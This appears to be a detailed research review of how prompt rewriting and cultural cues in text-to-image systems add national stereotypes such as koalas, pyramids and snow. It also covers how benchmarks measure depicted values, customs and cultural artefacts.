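Revision often includes translation into English. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 put every prompt into English. GPT-Image also translated many prompts, since about five in six of the originals were non-English but only 52.6% of its revised prompts were. This share ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the topic and the country-language pair.

Rewriting weakens the advice to write prompts in the local language for a more authentic picture, because the image model may never receive the prompt in that language. With GPT-Image, two prompts written in the same language may reach the image model in different languages.

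### How far does revision move the prompt?

To measure how much a cultural cue changes the revised prompt, Urman and colleagues compared it with the revised version of the same prompt without a country. They call the result the Contextual Markedness Score:

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two revised prompts

If the revised versions of "a living room" and "a living room in Italy" had a similarity of 0.70, the markedness would be 0.30. A country's score is the average over all its prompts.

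The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom, at 0.24 to 0.35, and then Germany. Finland with Finnish prompts scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. The length of the revised prompts explained almost none of the variation.

The ranking shows that the default is closest to the United States. A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a prompt about Finland should produce something different from the default.

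Part of the ranking may come from language. The neutral prompts are in English, but the only cultural sets in English are those for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia and one of the two for India. A Finnish prompt could drift in meaning through translation alone. The researchers also had to translate GPT-Image's non-English revisions back into English before scoring them, which left translation artifacts in the data. For example, GPT-Image's ten most distinctive words for mainland China include "information", "locate" and "tidy". But language can't explain the whole ranking, because German prompts about Germany scored lower than English prompts about Australia or India.

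The score to expect from chance is also unclear. Revision is partly random, and Google's *Use prompt rewriter* shows two different rewrites of the same prompt. Two revisions of "a living room" would presumably also score above zero, even though neither names a country. Some of the 0.21 for the United States may therefore come from random variation rather than the country name. The order of the countries is more trustworthy than the individual scores.

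### Snow in every prompt

Markedness can't distinguish a revision that adds suitable local details from one that adds the same few clichés every time. For this, Urman and colleagues devised a Cultural Flattening Score, based on the words that revision adds. They removed the names of countries, cities and landmarks, and then looked for words that were frequent in the revised prompts for one country but rare in those for others. The score combines two proportions:

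prevalence = distinctive words ÷ all the different words added for that country

spread = prompts that gained at least one of the ten most distinctive words ÷ all prompts

flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

Suppose revision adds 1,000 different words to the 280 prompts for Switzerland, and 200 of those words are distinctive. The prevalence is 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.20. If 252 of the 280 prompts gain at least one of the top ten words, such as "alps", "chalet" or "snow", the spread is 0.90. The flattening score is (0.20 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.55.

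The numbers in this paragraph are invented but realistic. Switzerland and the Nordic countries had the highest scores, with a prevalence of 15–22% and a spread of 77–96%. Finland reached 0.55 in GPT-Image with Swedish prompts, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every language and system. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

The formula doesn't quite match the researchers' own definition. They write that only high prevalence combined with high spread indicates flattening, and that they chose this kind of average to penalise imbalance. But a high spread can still make up for a low prevalence. A country with 0.55 on both measures would get the same score as Switzerland in the example. A geometric mean (the square root of their product) would give the balanced country 0.55 and Switzerland 0.42.

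The result for Switzerland still looks sound, because spread is the measure that shows whether the same features appear regardless of subject. High prevalence could even be a good sign, since a varied local vocabulary would also raise it. China and Ukraine generally had higher prevalence but lower spread, which suggests that revision added more local words, mainly where they were relevant.

The choice of which words to remove probably affected the ranking more. The filter dropped "Eiffel" and "Matterhorn" as landmarks but kept "pyramid" and "alps". It also kept region names, so calling a Finnish street "Nordic" counts toward flattening but calling it "Finnish" doesn't. These choices may have raised the scores for Finland, Sweden and Switzerland and lowered France's.

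### Koalas and pyramids

To find out whether the added words were stereotypes, the researchers read the 20 most distinctive ones for each pairing. Those for Finland included "snow", "pine" and "birch", even though the prompts covered subjects such as advertising and politics. Egypt's included "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic", and Mexico's included "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus". DALL-E 3's words for the United States also included stereotypes, such as "eagle", "picket" and "baseball".

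The paper also prints some randomly selected examples, which show how much a short prompt can grow:

| System | Original prompt (in English) | Some of what revision added |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | "an opposition politician in Australia" | the Sydney Opera House, a koala in a eucalyptus tree |
| DALL-E 3 | "a person doing sports in Egypt" | a run along the Nile, pyramids in the background |
| Imagen 4 | "a person dressed for a party in Morocco" | a silk kaftan or takchita with gold embroidery, a lavish riad |
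| GPT-Image-1.5 | "a lawyer in Finland" | snow-dusted buildings, a Finnish flag motif |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | "a party in Ukraine" | embroidered shirts, yellow and blue ribbons |

The original prompts are mild cultural prompts, but the image model receives detailed ones. When a user types "in Egypt" just to set the location, the system can add pyramids to the prompt. This makes studies that tested short prompts on commercial systems harder to interpret, because the image model may never have received a short prompt.

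Not every addition is a cliché. The Egyptian runner wears light sports clothes, which are more sensible than the robes and suits Alsudais found in pictures of jogging. The Moroccan outfit could suit a formal party, though the prompt didn't specify what kind of party.

The word lists also don't show how often each word appeared. A spread of 90% for Switzerland means that 90% of prompts gained at least one of the ten listed words, which might be "fondue" in one prompt and merely "lake" in another. The researchers decided which words were stereotypes themselves, rather than asking people from all the countries.

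### Does the revised wording change the picture?

The pictures broadly followed the revised text. The more a cultural cue changed the revised prompt, the more it tended to change the picture, with a correlation of 0.27 for DALL-E 3, 0.28 for GPT-Image and 0.50 for Imagen. Urman and colleagues also had an image-reading model describe every picture. On average, 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in the descriptions, depending on the system, were also among the most distinctive words in the revised prompts.

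But an image model might have put pyramids in its pictures of Egypt even without the revision. To test this, the researchers ran both the original prompts and GPT-Image's revisions through FLUX.2 [dev] and SDXL Lightning, a fast version of SDXL. Neither model revises prompts unless asked to. The test used about 270 English prompts each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and kept all other settings the same.

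The image-reading model then described the pictures, and the researchers counted how often each word appeared. These are some of the statistically significant changes:

| Country and model | Word in the description | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, FLUX.2 | "union" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| UK, SDXL | "union" | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| UK, FLUX.2 | "rain" | 0.0% | 8.8% |
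| Australia, FLUX.2 | "desert" | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| United States, FLUX.2 | "suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| India, FLUX.2 | "kurta" | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| India, SDXL | "unpaved" | 6.7% | 0.0% |

This is strong evidence that revision caused much of the stereotyping in these pictures. About one in nine FLUX.2 pictures made with "in the UK" alone had a flag in their descriptions, and revision raised that to two in five. A mild cultural prompt can therefore produce fewer clichés when the system doesn't rewrite it.

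Some of the changes have little to do with culture. Revision made sunrises and sunsets more common in SDXL's pictures for both Australia and the United States, apparently to make them more attractive. Markedness in FLUX.2's pictures typically rose most for the United States (by 0.084) and least for India (by 0.033), so part of the increase probably comes from adding detail of any kind. The individual words are better evidence of stereotyping than the markedness scores.

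### What the flattening scores add

The average flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. These figures are on a different scale from the earlier ones. FLUX.2's score for the United Kingdom rose to 1.29, but an average of two proportions cannot exceed 1, so the researchers seem to have added prevalence and spread without dividing by two. Halving the averages gives a rise from about 0.37 to 0.43 for SDXL and from 0.42 to 0.49 for FLUX.2.

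The United Kingdom accounts for about half of the increase in SDXL's average score and 80% of the increase in FLUX.2's. Without the United Kingdom, FLUX.2's average would have risen only from 0.85 to 0.88 on the paper's scale. The score rose for all four countries in both models, but the increases for the United States and India were small.

Those increases were probably small for different reasons. Revision added few distinctive words for the United States. For India, the pictures were already full of cultural markers. FLUX.2 produced bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and revision added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (patterns drawn on the ground). In SDXL, revision did not significantly increase India's markedness.

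Revision may have removed one stereotype of India while adding others. The words "unpaved" and "barefoot" were distinctive of SDXL's pictures only when it received the original prompts. Urman and colleagues suggest that revision replaced generic details with specifically Indian ones. But dirt roads and bare feet also resemble the images of poverty that researchers have found for other countries, and some people might prefer marigolds to these details.

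India is an important exception because many countries may be more like India than like the United Kingdom. Image models are trained on plenty of ordinary British scenes with English captions, so they may add a red telephone box only when the prompt is rewritten. For a country that appears less often in the training data, the model's own associations may already be narrow, in which case turning off prompt revision wouldn't solve the problem. Bianchi and colleagues found such a case when Stable Diffusion kept producing huts in response to prompts for an African man with a mansion.

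### Switzerland in three languages

The main causal test used only English prompts, so it couldn't show what revision adds when the original is in another language. Urman and colleagues ran a smaller test on Switzerland, again with SDXL and FLUX.2. They made pictures from each of the 280 prompts in three ways:

- a German, French or Italian version, without revision
- an English version with "in Switzerland", without revision
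- GPT-Image's revision of that English version

Comparing the unrevised versions shows the effect of language, and comparing the two English versions shows the effect of revision.

When the system rewrote the prompts, recognisably cultural words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue" appeared in the descriptions of the pictures. Changing the prompt's language produced differences such as "billboard", "shrine" and "stovetop", which have no obvious link to Switzerland. This fits the earlier finding that a foreign-language prompt can change a picture a lot without making it look more like the country.

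The researchers also measured how far the descriptions moved. With revision alone, the typical distance was 0.78 in SDXL and 0.69 in FLUX.2. When the language changed as well, it was 0.85–0.89 in SDXL and 0.71–0.75 in FLUX.2. They conclude that revision has an effect beyond that of language.

The words support this better than the distances do. The paper doesn't report a separate distance for the change of language, or how much two pictures from the same prompt would differ by chance. In the main test, pictures from unrevised prompts were typically 0.53 to 0.78 away from the neutral ones, so 0.78 isn't obviously large. The researchers also kept pictures from non-English prompts even when the pictures didn't show the requested subject, which could exaggerate the effect of language.

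The test also revised only the English version of the prompt, whereas a Swiss user who writes in German has the German prompt revised. A direct test would revise every language version and give the results to the same image model. That would show whether starting in German rather than English leads to fewer images of the Alps.

### Rewriting can also reduce bias

Companies revise prompts partly to make pictures more diverse. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which describes DALL-E 3 on the company's Azure cloud service, revision was meant to improve safety and produce "more diverse and higher-quality images". A possible example appears in WORLDVIEW, where DALL-E 3 turned the neutral prompt "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father and three children, one Black, one South Asian and one Middle Eastern.

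That family is more varied than a white American default, but naming a country seems to reduce variety, as with the koala for Australia and the pyramids for Egypt. Similarly, in Microsoft's own example, the revised prompt for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline adds the Space Needle and Mount Rainier. Most people would probably welcome those landmarks in a picture of the skyline, but this kind of addition is more of a problem when the subject is a politician or a runner.

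Other experiments suggest that the revision model's instructions matter a lot. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had language models modify prompts for SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. The pictures became significantly more diverse and less biased, with bias defined as an unfair departure from population statistics. The method worked especially well for less advanced image models, but with elaborate prompts it sometimes produced pictures that didn't match what the user wanted.

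A language model can also affect the picture without rewriting the prompt. Many recent image models use one as their text encoder and give it a system prompt, a fixed instruction for interpreting what the user typed. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) found that these instructions can add assumptions about people to neutral prompts such as "A botanist". Removing the instructions weakened the association with gender in the embeddings. When the researchers had the language model turn its internal representations back into text, the text often mentioned gender and agreed with the people in the pictures 64% of the time.

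They then had the language model write a new instruction for each prompt that kept whatever the user had specified and encouraged variety in the rest. This reduced demographic bias with almost no loss of accuracy. On a standard test of whether pictures match their prompts, Qwen-Image scored 0.874 with the new instructions and 0.877 without them.

Their study counts FLUX.2 among the models with a language model inside, so a language model influences FLUX.2's pictures even when nobody has revised the prompt. This doesn't undermine the causal test by Urman and colleagues, because the original and revised prompts went through the same encoder.

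Both Peinl's study and *Aligned but Stereotypical?* are mainly about which people appear when the prompt doesn't specify. Varying people's age or gender is easier than deciding what an ordinary street in Cairo should contain. An instruction to avoid landmarks unless the user asks for them would be simple to test with WORLDVIEW.

### What users can see and switch off

Two of the three systems in the audit have been retired or scheduled for shutdown. OpenAI retired DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026, according to *Images*, its reference for developers. Google announced in *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* that all Imagen models would shut down as early as 17 August 2026. The same clichés appeared in systems from two companies, more than a year apart, so they may well persist in newer systems, but the audit can't confirm that.

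Users had more control over prompt rewriting in Imagen than the audit implies. Urman and colleagues write that they had no control over it in DALL-E 3 or Imagen, and Microsoft's documentation confirms this for DALL-E 3 on Azure. But Google let developers turn off rewriting in Imagen 4 on its Vertex AI platform with a single setting, while warning that the pictures might get worse or match the prompt less closely. Rewriting was on by default, and the system returned the rewritten text only for prompts of fewer than 30 words, so developers couldn't check how it had changed a longer, more careful cultural prompt.

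When developers use OpenAI's current image models through the Responses API, which generates images as part of a conversation, a general language model automatically revises the prompt. OpenAI returns the revised prompt with the image but lists no option for turning revision off. In the simpler Image API, the GPT Image models return no revised prompt, and the documentation doesn't make clear whether the prompt is left unchanged or revised without being shown.

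Newer models may also make these decisions in ways that are harder to inspect. GPT-Image-2.6 has a "complexity" setting that controls how much the model plans before rendering the picture. The default is high, and OpenAI warns that more planning can "introduce unwanted changes". Google recommends replacing Imagen 4's standard version with a Gemini model set to a high "thinking level". If cultural clichés enter during planning or thinking, researchers may have no revised prompt to check for them.

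Prompt rewriting is easier to control in FLUX.2. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the open version, FLUX.2 [dev], rewrites a prompt only if the user asks for it. The commercial FLUX.2 [pro] has a similar option, which is off by default on the hosting service Replicate (*black-forest-labs/flux-2-pro*). These models offer the best chance of finding out what a mild cultural prompt does without rewriting.

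Developers who use the Responses API can read the revised prompt and check it for additions such as a koala. But if they delete the koala and resubmit the text the same way, the system will revise it again. Someone who uses only a chat window may have to ask for an ordinary street with no landmarks, flags or traditional costumes, and the revision model may change that instruction too.

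## Do cultural prompts change customs and values, or only visible markers?

Visible cultural markers, such as a koala behind a politician, are easier to notice in an image than values, such as who gets to speak in a classroom. Given the prompt "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom", an image model could show a teacher leading the class while students raise their hands, or a teacher leaning in to listen to one of them. Both match the prompt, but they imply different ideas about authority.

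In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede distinguishes values from symbols, heroes and rituals, which he treats as relatively superficial practices. He argues that national cultures differ mostly in their values. In a picture, a flag is a symbol, a bow is a ritual, and the deference behind the bow reflects a value. Most of the clothing and props that earlier studies counted are symbols, so those studies can't show whether a cultural prompt also changes how the people in an image behave.

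### Measuring values in a picture

Lyu and colleagues built a benchmark called VisionValueBench to find out. It uses Hofstede's six dimensions, which summarise survey answers as national scores from 0 to 100:

| Dimension | What a high score means | US | China | India | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People accept unequal authority | 40 | 80 | 77 | 64 |
| Individualism | Personal autonomy comes before duties to a group | 60 | 43 | 24 | 19 |
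| Achievement | Success and competition come before care and quality of life | 62 | 66 | 56 | 34 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People want certainty and fixed procedures | 46 | 30 | 40 | 64 |
| Long-term orientation | Perseverance and adaptation come before quick returns and established norms | 50 | 77 | 51 | 67 |
| Indulgence | People enjoy life freely, with little restraint | 68 | 24 | 26 | 45 |

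To write prompts that leave these values open, the researchers had a language model turn each of 2,953 questions from an existing test of language models into a scene. They removed 180 scenes whose wording already favoured one side, such as a person "indulging in their favorite dessert". From the rest they drew 960 at random, 160 for each dimension.

Unlike many earlier studies, this one varied language and country independently. Each English scene appeared once without a country and again with an added sentence such as "Set the scene in China." The Chinese versions also named either no country, China or the United States.

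The six systems were GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6-Flash, HiDream-O1, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4.0. Three image-reading models each list the visible evidence in a picture for either side of a dimension. They then check the combined list, and a side counts as supported if at least two of the models find valid evidence for it. Nationality, ethnicity and cultural markers never count by themselves, so putting the teacher in a traditional robe wouldn't change the result.

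The score for a dimension compares the two sides:

score = (pictures supporting only the high side − pictures supporting only the low side) ÷ pictures supporting at least one side

The power distance score excludes pictures with no evidence for either hierarchy or equality. Suppose 100 pictures set in the United States contain such evidence, and 15 support only hierarchy, 75 support only equality and 10 support both. The score is (15 − 75) ÷ 100 = −0.60. If the counts for the same scenes set in China are 30, 59 and 11, the score is (30 − 59) ÷ 100 = −0.29. This is 0.31 higher, although 59 of the 100 pictures still support only equality.

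### Changing the language and changing the country

All six systems had similar leanings. Their pictures strongly favoured equality over hierarchy (scores between −0.60 and −0.79) and enjoyment over restraint (0.53 to 0.80). They also favoured long-term orientation and, less strongly, care over achievement. Most leaned toward individualism, but MAI's score was close to zero.

The scenes themselves may explain some of this. A family setting its house rules is perhaps easier to draw as a friendly discussion than as a decree, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that opposite values may not be equally easy to depict. Changes between versions of the same scene are more informative, because the scene stays constant. For each change of prompt, the six systems and six dimensions give 36 comparisons:

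| Change in the prompt | Median change in score | Leaning kept its direction | Statistically clear changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, no country | 0.07 | 36 of 36 | 0 |
| No country to United States, in English | 0.05 | 35 of 36 | 0 |
| No country to China, in English | 0.14 | 32 of 36 | 7 |
| United States to China, in English | 0.08 | 32 of 36 | 9 |
| United States to China, in Chinese | 0.09 | 33 of 36 | 6 |

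Switching from English to Chinese had an average effect of at most 0.09 on any dimension. The largest change in any one system was 0.20, so the small averages don't hide large changes in opposite directions. The language of a prompt affected older models more, but it often led to images of butterflies or forests rather than anything a viewer could identify as a value.

Naming a country had a larger effect, mainly on power distance and individualism. Changing the country from the United States to China raised power distance by 0.31 in English prompts and 0.28 in Chinese ones, and lowered individualism by 0.22 and 0.18, respectively. Both changes occurred in all six systems. Adding "the United States" to a prompt without a country changed very little, which suggests that the default scene was already close to an American one in both values and furniture.

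One of the published examples shows a guest with a higher-status host. When the prompt named no country or named the United States, Nano Banana 2 drew the two talking face to face. When it named China, the guest bowed slightly and held out an object with both hands to an older host in a Zhongshan suit, the style of jacket associated with Mao. The country cue changed the clothes, the greeting and the relationship between the two people.

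Hindi and Thai prompts gave similar results in the three commercial systems, with a median change from English of 0.07 for Hindi and 0.08 for Thai. Lyu and colleagues left out the open-weight models, such as HiDream, which didn't produce a couple when asked in Thai or Hindi for a married couple spending their leisure time. Setting the scene in India or Thailand instead of the United States raised power distance and lowered individualism in all three commercial systems.

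Other values hardly changed. In a repeat test, the researchers used the three open-weight systems to make five pictures per prompt for 240 of the scenes. On average across the systems, adding China to the prompt raised power distance by 0.30 but lowered indulgence by only 0.04, although the surveys put the United States and China slightly further apart on indulgence than on power distance. Long-term orientation barely changed either. This test scored every picture on every dimension, and some scenes, such as holidays, favour enjoyment wherever they take place. Even so, naming China seems to have changed how people in the pictures treated one another without adding the other values surveys report for the country.

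Prompt revision can affect values too. One prompt described a person who had chosen between a family celebration and an enjoyable plan of their own. HiDream's rewriting model changed this to a joyful person on a mountain summit with outstretched arms and left out the family. The judges found only collectivism in the picture HiDream made from the original prompt, and only individualism in the one it made from the rewritten prompt.

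### Excitement and calm

Images can also convey emotions that the prompt doesn't mention. Studies of people have found that Americans tend to prefer excited forms of happiness and East Asians calmer ones. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether image models follow this pattern when the prompt language changes. They prompted DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, to imagine being human and draw a personal success or failure. The prompts were in English or Chinese and named no country.

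Chinese prompts produced more excited and fewer calm pictures of success, the opposite of what we would expect if Chinese wording brought Chinese emotional norms with it. In pictures of failure, quiet emotions such as sadness also shifted against the human pattern, while the prompt language made no clear difference to high-energy emotions such as stress.

The choice of model had a more predictable effect. The judges classed 41 success pictures from iRAG-1.0 as calm and two from DALL-E 3, in line with the difference between East Asians and Americans. But there was only one model from each country, so the gap could come from any difference between the two products.

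Hu and colleagues call such patterns, which come from training and don't match any human culture, "machine culture". That may be right, but their language result has a simpler possible cause. Two image-reading models classified the emotions, using instructions in the same language as the original prompt. The models may therefore have applied the word for "high arousal" differently in Chinese and English, even to similar pictures. The researchers didn't check the labels against human ones. Urman and colleagues also found that DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts in English before generating images, so Chinese could affect the pictures only through differences that remained in the English version.

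A second task gave more support for prompting in the local language. When asked for a landscape with a house, a tree, a river and a person, the models added an average of 10.7 other objects for Chinese prompts and 8.9 for English ones. East Asians also tend to include more context in their drawings. They tend to draw higher horizons too, but the prompt language had no clear effect on horizon height.

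### How far to trust the judges

Lyu and colleagues compared their model judges with people. Nine annotators with backgrounds in China, India, the United States and Korea reviewed 60 pictures, with three annotators per picture. They decided whether each picture supported either side of each of the six dimensions. The models agreed with the majority in 84.2% of these decisions. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is similar to the 0.62 among the annotators, though the two figures use slightly different statistics.

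The model judges mostly erred by missing evidence. They found support for a value in 202 cases, and people agreed with 187 of them, but people found support in 286. If the model judges miss evidence equally often on both sides and for every country, the comparisons still hold. If they detect a friendly chat more readily than quiet deference, every country will look too egalitarian. People also worked mainly from evidence the models had proposed, so they may have missed some of the same things.

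A further test checked whether the method could detect a value known to be in the prompt. The researchers added one concrete detail expressing a particular value to a scene, then hid that detail from the judges. The judges recovered the intended attitude to power in 79% of pictures, compared with 33% for pictures from the neutral prompt. For uncertainty avoidance, the figures were 56% and 17%. Some of those misses occurred because the image models did not draw what the prompt described. When the prompt described a nervous speaker reading word for word from a script while the family watched anxiously, two systems drew a composed speaker and a calm audience.

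The model judges are less reliable at comparing how strongly two pictures express a value. A majority of the human raters considered the pictures about equal in 30 of 60 pairs, but the models did so in only five. The score therefore records only whether a picture shows evidence of the value, so a slight nod can count as much as a deep bow.

The more serious doubt is whether models know what a gesture means locally. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries. The pictures in each pair differ in one culturally important detail, and a model must classify the behaviour in both as meaningful, offensive or neutral. In one Japanese pair, a guest gives a plate decorated with four koi in one picture and three in the other. Four is a bad choice because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death.

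The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, classified both pictures correctly in 25.3% of pairs, compared with about 11% for random guessing. When Yerukola and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions, the best result was still 45.3%, so the models' main difficulty is probably knowing the norms rather than recognizing what is in the picture.

VisionValueBench sets an easier task, tests newer models and uses written criteria. But it applies the same criteria to every country, even though the meaning of a gesture can vary between countries. Offering something with both hands can be ordinary politeness in China, even between equals. If a judge reads it as submission, Chinese etiquette alone will raise the power distance score. Annotators familiar with China reviewed 60 of the Chinese pictures, which reduces this risk, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

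### Is matching the average a success?

Hofstede's scores are a questionable target. According to LibreTexts' *Critique of Hofstede's Theory*, the original results came from IBM employees, mainly in marketing and sales, and 15 of the 40 countries had fewer than 200 respondents. Lyu and colleagues used a version with a 2023 update to individualism and long-term orientation, but it still treats each country as a single culture.

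*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. A realistic set of images of Chinese classrooms should therefore include strict teachers, informal ones and many in between. If every teacher had the same moderately high authority, the set could match the national average and still be a stereotype. *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models* goes further and argues that national scores can't characterise individuals or groups within a country, which would include the family or classroom shown in an image.

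Lyu and colleagues avoid the worst version of this mistake. They check whether the change across many pictures goes in the same direction as the difference between two countries, and don't expect any single picture to match a national score. They also warn against using the benchmark to rank cultures or infer a person's values.

The direction in which a cultural prompt shifts a model's pictures still isn't enough to show whether the model has learned about a country or only a stereotype. Surveys rate China, India and Thailand as more hierarchical and less individualistic than the United States, which also fits the stereotype of deferential, group-minded Asians. A model that had learned only the stereotype would shift its pictures in the right direction for all three countries. Uncertainty avoidance is a better test because Thailand scores higher than the United States and China scores lower.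 A model that had learned about the two countries separately should shift its pictures in opposite directions, while one that had learned only a general idea of "Asia" would shift them in the same direction.

The pictures for China at least stayed varied enough that most leanings kept their direction. Naming the country made hierarchy more common but not universal. People in China would have to judge whether the deferential pictures were convincing, because the score doesn't measure that.

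### Customs that the prompt leaves unsaid

Customs are easier to check than values, because local people can say what should be in the picture. A model can also substitute a visible marker for the custom itself. In Indonesia, "elephant ant man" is a hand game like rock-paper-scissors. In an example from *Culture in Action*, an image model responded to the name by drawing elephants, and CLIPScore gave that picture a higher score than a more accurate one.

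That study covered 576 social activities in 16 countries. All six models tested depicted activities more faithfully for the five Global North countries than for the 11 in the Global South. The models did best on widely shared activities such as concerts and meals, and worst on more local ones such as celebrations. Language models wrote the lists of what each picture should contain, but people from those countries marked 90% of the items as correct.

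The CulturalFrames benchmark by Nayak and colleagues has 983 prompts about greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates in ten countries. A language model drafted the prompts from an educational guide to cultural practices, and at least two of three people from the relevant country had to approve each one. Human raters then judged whether the generated images met the expectations stated in the prompt and those implied by the culture.

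A prompt described a family sharing Peking duck in a Shanghai restaurant. One rater complained that the people had forks and spoons instead of chopsticks, and another that the pancakes and condiments were missing. The prompt didn't mention chopsticks, pancakes or condiments, but anyone who knows the dish would expect them. Another prompt described a Polish father taking a Christmas carp out of the bathtub. The picture included the carp and the bathtub, but the father was dressed like Santa Claus and there was snow in the tub. The model had added the best-known symbols of Christmas to a custom that has nothing to do with them.

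In the study, raters gave less than full marks for matching the prompt in 44% of cases. Of these imperfect ratings, 68% involved a failure to meet stated expectations and 49% a failure to meet unstated ones, with some involving both. These are about 30% and 22% of all ratings. Images therefore missed what the prompt stated more often than what it left unstated, and they missed even customs that it spelled out. For instance, when a prompt asked for visitors removing their shoes before entering a Hindu temple, the visitors kept them on.

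About two thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned something stated in the prompt, compared with only about a third from Japan and Iran, where raters mostly objected to missing rituals, clothing or local settings. A picture for Iran is therefore more likely to match the prompt's wording and still look wrong to an Iranian. GPT-Image, the most accurate of the four models, made roughly as many errors on unstated details as on stated ones, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev mostly got stated details wrong.

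CulturalFrames has no versions of its prompts without the cultural context, so it can't show how much naming the country helped. It does show how much can still be wrong when that context is included. The researchers also took 20 prompts from India, Poland and China that had already produced cultural errors and inspected four pictures for each. For every prompt, at least three of the four pictures had the same error. If a picture of a Hindu wedding lacks a priest, generating another from the same prompt is therefore unlikely to fix it.

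## Do detailed cultural prompts work better than mild ones?

If a picture of a Hindu wedding has no priest, the user can turn the mild cultural prompt into a detailed one by adding the priest and the sacred fire. The evidence suggests such details often help, especially for objects that rarely appear in training captions. But few experiments compare a description with a country name alone, because most start from a prompt that already names the object.

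### The name, the category and the country

*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested how much information an image model needs to draw a cultural object. It used 300 artefacts from 64 countries, taken from Wikimedia, with 50 each from food, fashion, art, architecture, celebrations and famous people. The shortest prompt gave only the artefact's name, such as jiaozi. Three longer versions added the category (dumpling), the country (China) or both.

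All four versions of the prompt included the word "jiaozi", whereas a mild cultural prompt would be something like "a dumpling from China". The benchmark therefore measures what helps people who already know the object's name.

Even the exact name is often not enough to get an accurate image. For banku, a Ghanaian dish of fermented dough, the name alone produced an image of a bank, and adding "from Ghana" produced a man. Food appeared only when the prompt also called banku a type of dumpling, and a Ghanaian rater said it looked like a generic dumpling. Describing banku as a smooth ball of dough served with soup or fish might have worked better, since the word "dumpling" presumably leads the model to draw the filled kind.

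More detailed prompts didn't always help. DALL-E 3 drew a Greek amphora more accurately when the prompt gave more detail, but it still failed to draw a jebena, the Ethiopian clay coffee pot. Prompt revision may also have added details that the researchers didn't type.

Three people from each artefact's country rated pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. For the main cultural questions, they saw only pictures generated from the artefact's name alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for whether the picture showed the named artefact ranged from 2.18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.53 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Average ratings were higher, from 2.72 to 2.99, when people were asked how likely they were to find the pictured item in their country. But a picture could score well on that question without showing the named artefact. One Norwegian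 gave the top rating to a picture of mountains and fjords, although the prompt had asked for a Hardangerbunad, a traditional costume.

Some of the errors look easy to fix. "Jalangkote", the name of an Indonesian snack, produced an image of a stone building. "Pabellón criollo", a Venezuelan dish whose name contains the Spanish word for "pavilion", produced an image of something like a pavilion. A Venezuelan rater suggested telling the model that pabellón criollo is food.

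### How large is the gain?

To measure the effect of adding the category, Rege and colleagues compared the pictures with the model's own pictures of that category, such as ordinary dumplings:

gain = similarity with name and category − similarity with name only

Measured with SigLIP 2, a widely used embedding model, the average gain was 0.061 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.067 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Country averages, which pool several image and embedding models, ranged from about zero to 0.17, including 0.01 for the United States, 0.05 for Ghana and 0.13 for Tunisia. The country averages are rough because there were fewer than five artefacts per country on average.

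Adding the country to a prompt that already had the name and category changed each country's average score by at most about 0.02. The score measures closeness to a generic dumpling, so the generic banku scores well and a picture can't score higher by becoming more Ghanaian. The small change therefore doesn't show that adding the country is useless.

The gain is more useful as a sign of what the model hasn't learned. In the two newer models, artefacts that gained less from adding the category tended to get better ratings from people when the prompt gave only the name. The gain's correlations with ratings of whether the picture showed the right artefact were −0.27 and −0.32. These are weak, but the pattern is plausible, since a model that can already draw jiaozi from the name should gain little from being told that they are dumplings.

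### Looking up the object first

Most people couldn't describe a hangari, a Korean earthenware jar, from memory. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Culture-TRIP*, automated the research. Their method works in a loop:

1. Search Wikipedia for the object, and the wider web if Wikipedia has too little.
2. Have a language model, Llama 3 70B, work the relevant facts into the prompt, expanding one sentence to about three.
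3. Have the same model score the new prompt from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria: clarity, historical background, purpose, visual detail and comparison with a better-known object.
4. Stop if the total exceeds 40 out of 50, or after five rounds. Otherwise, have the model suggest improvements and return to step 2.

One version of the hangari prompt explained that Koreans ferment food in these clay jars. It scored 34, with only 6 for visual detail and 4 for comparison. The next version added a rounded body, a narrow neck and two small handles, and compared the jar to Japanese and Chinese pots. It scored 44, so the loop stopped.

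The comparison is a clever addition, because an image model that has rarely encountered the word "hangari" may have learned much more about clay jars with narrow necks. But the loop doesn't include a check of the generated image, so a prompt can score 44 and still produce the wrong jar. The same model also writes and grades the prompt.

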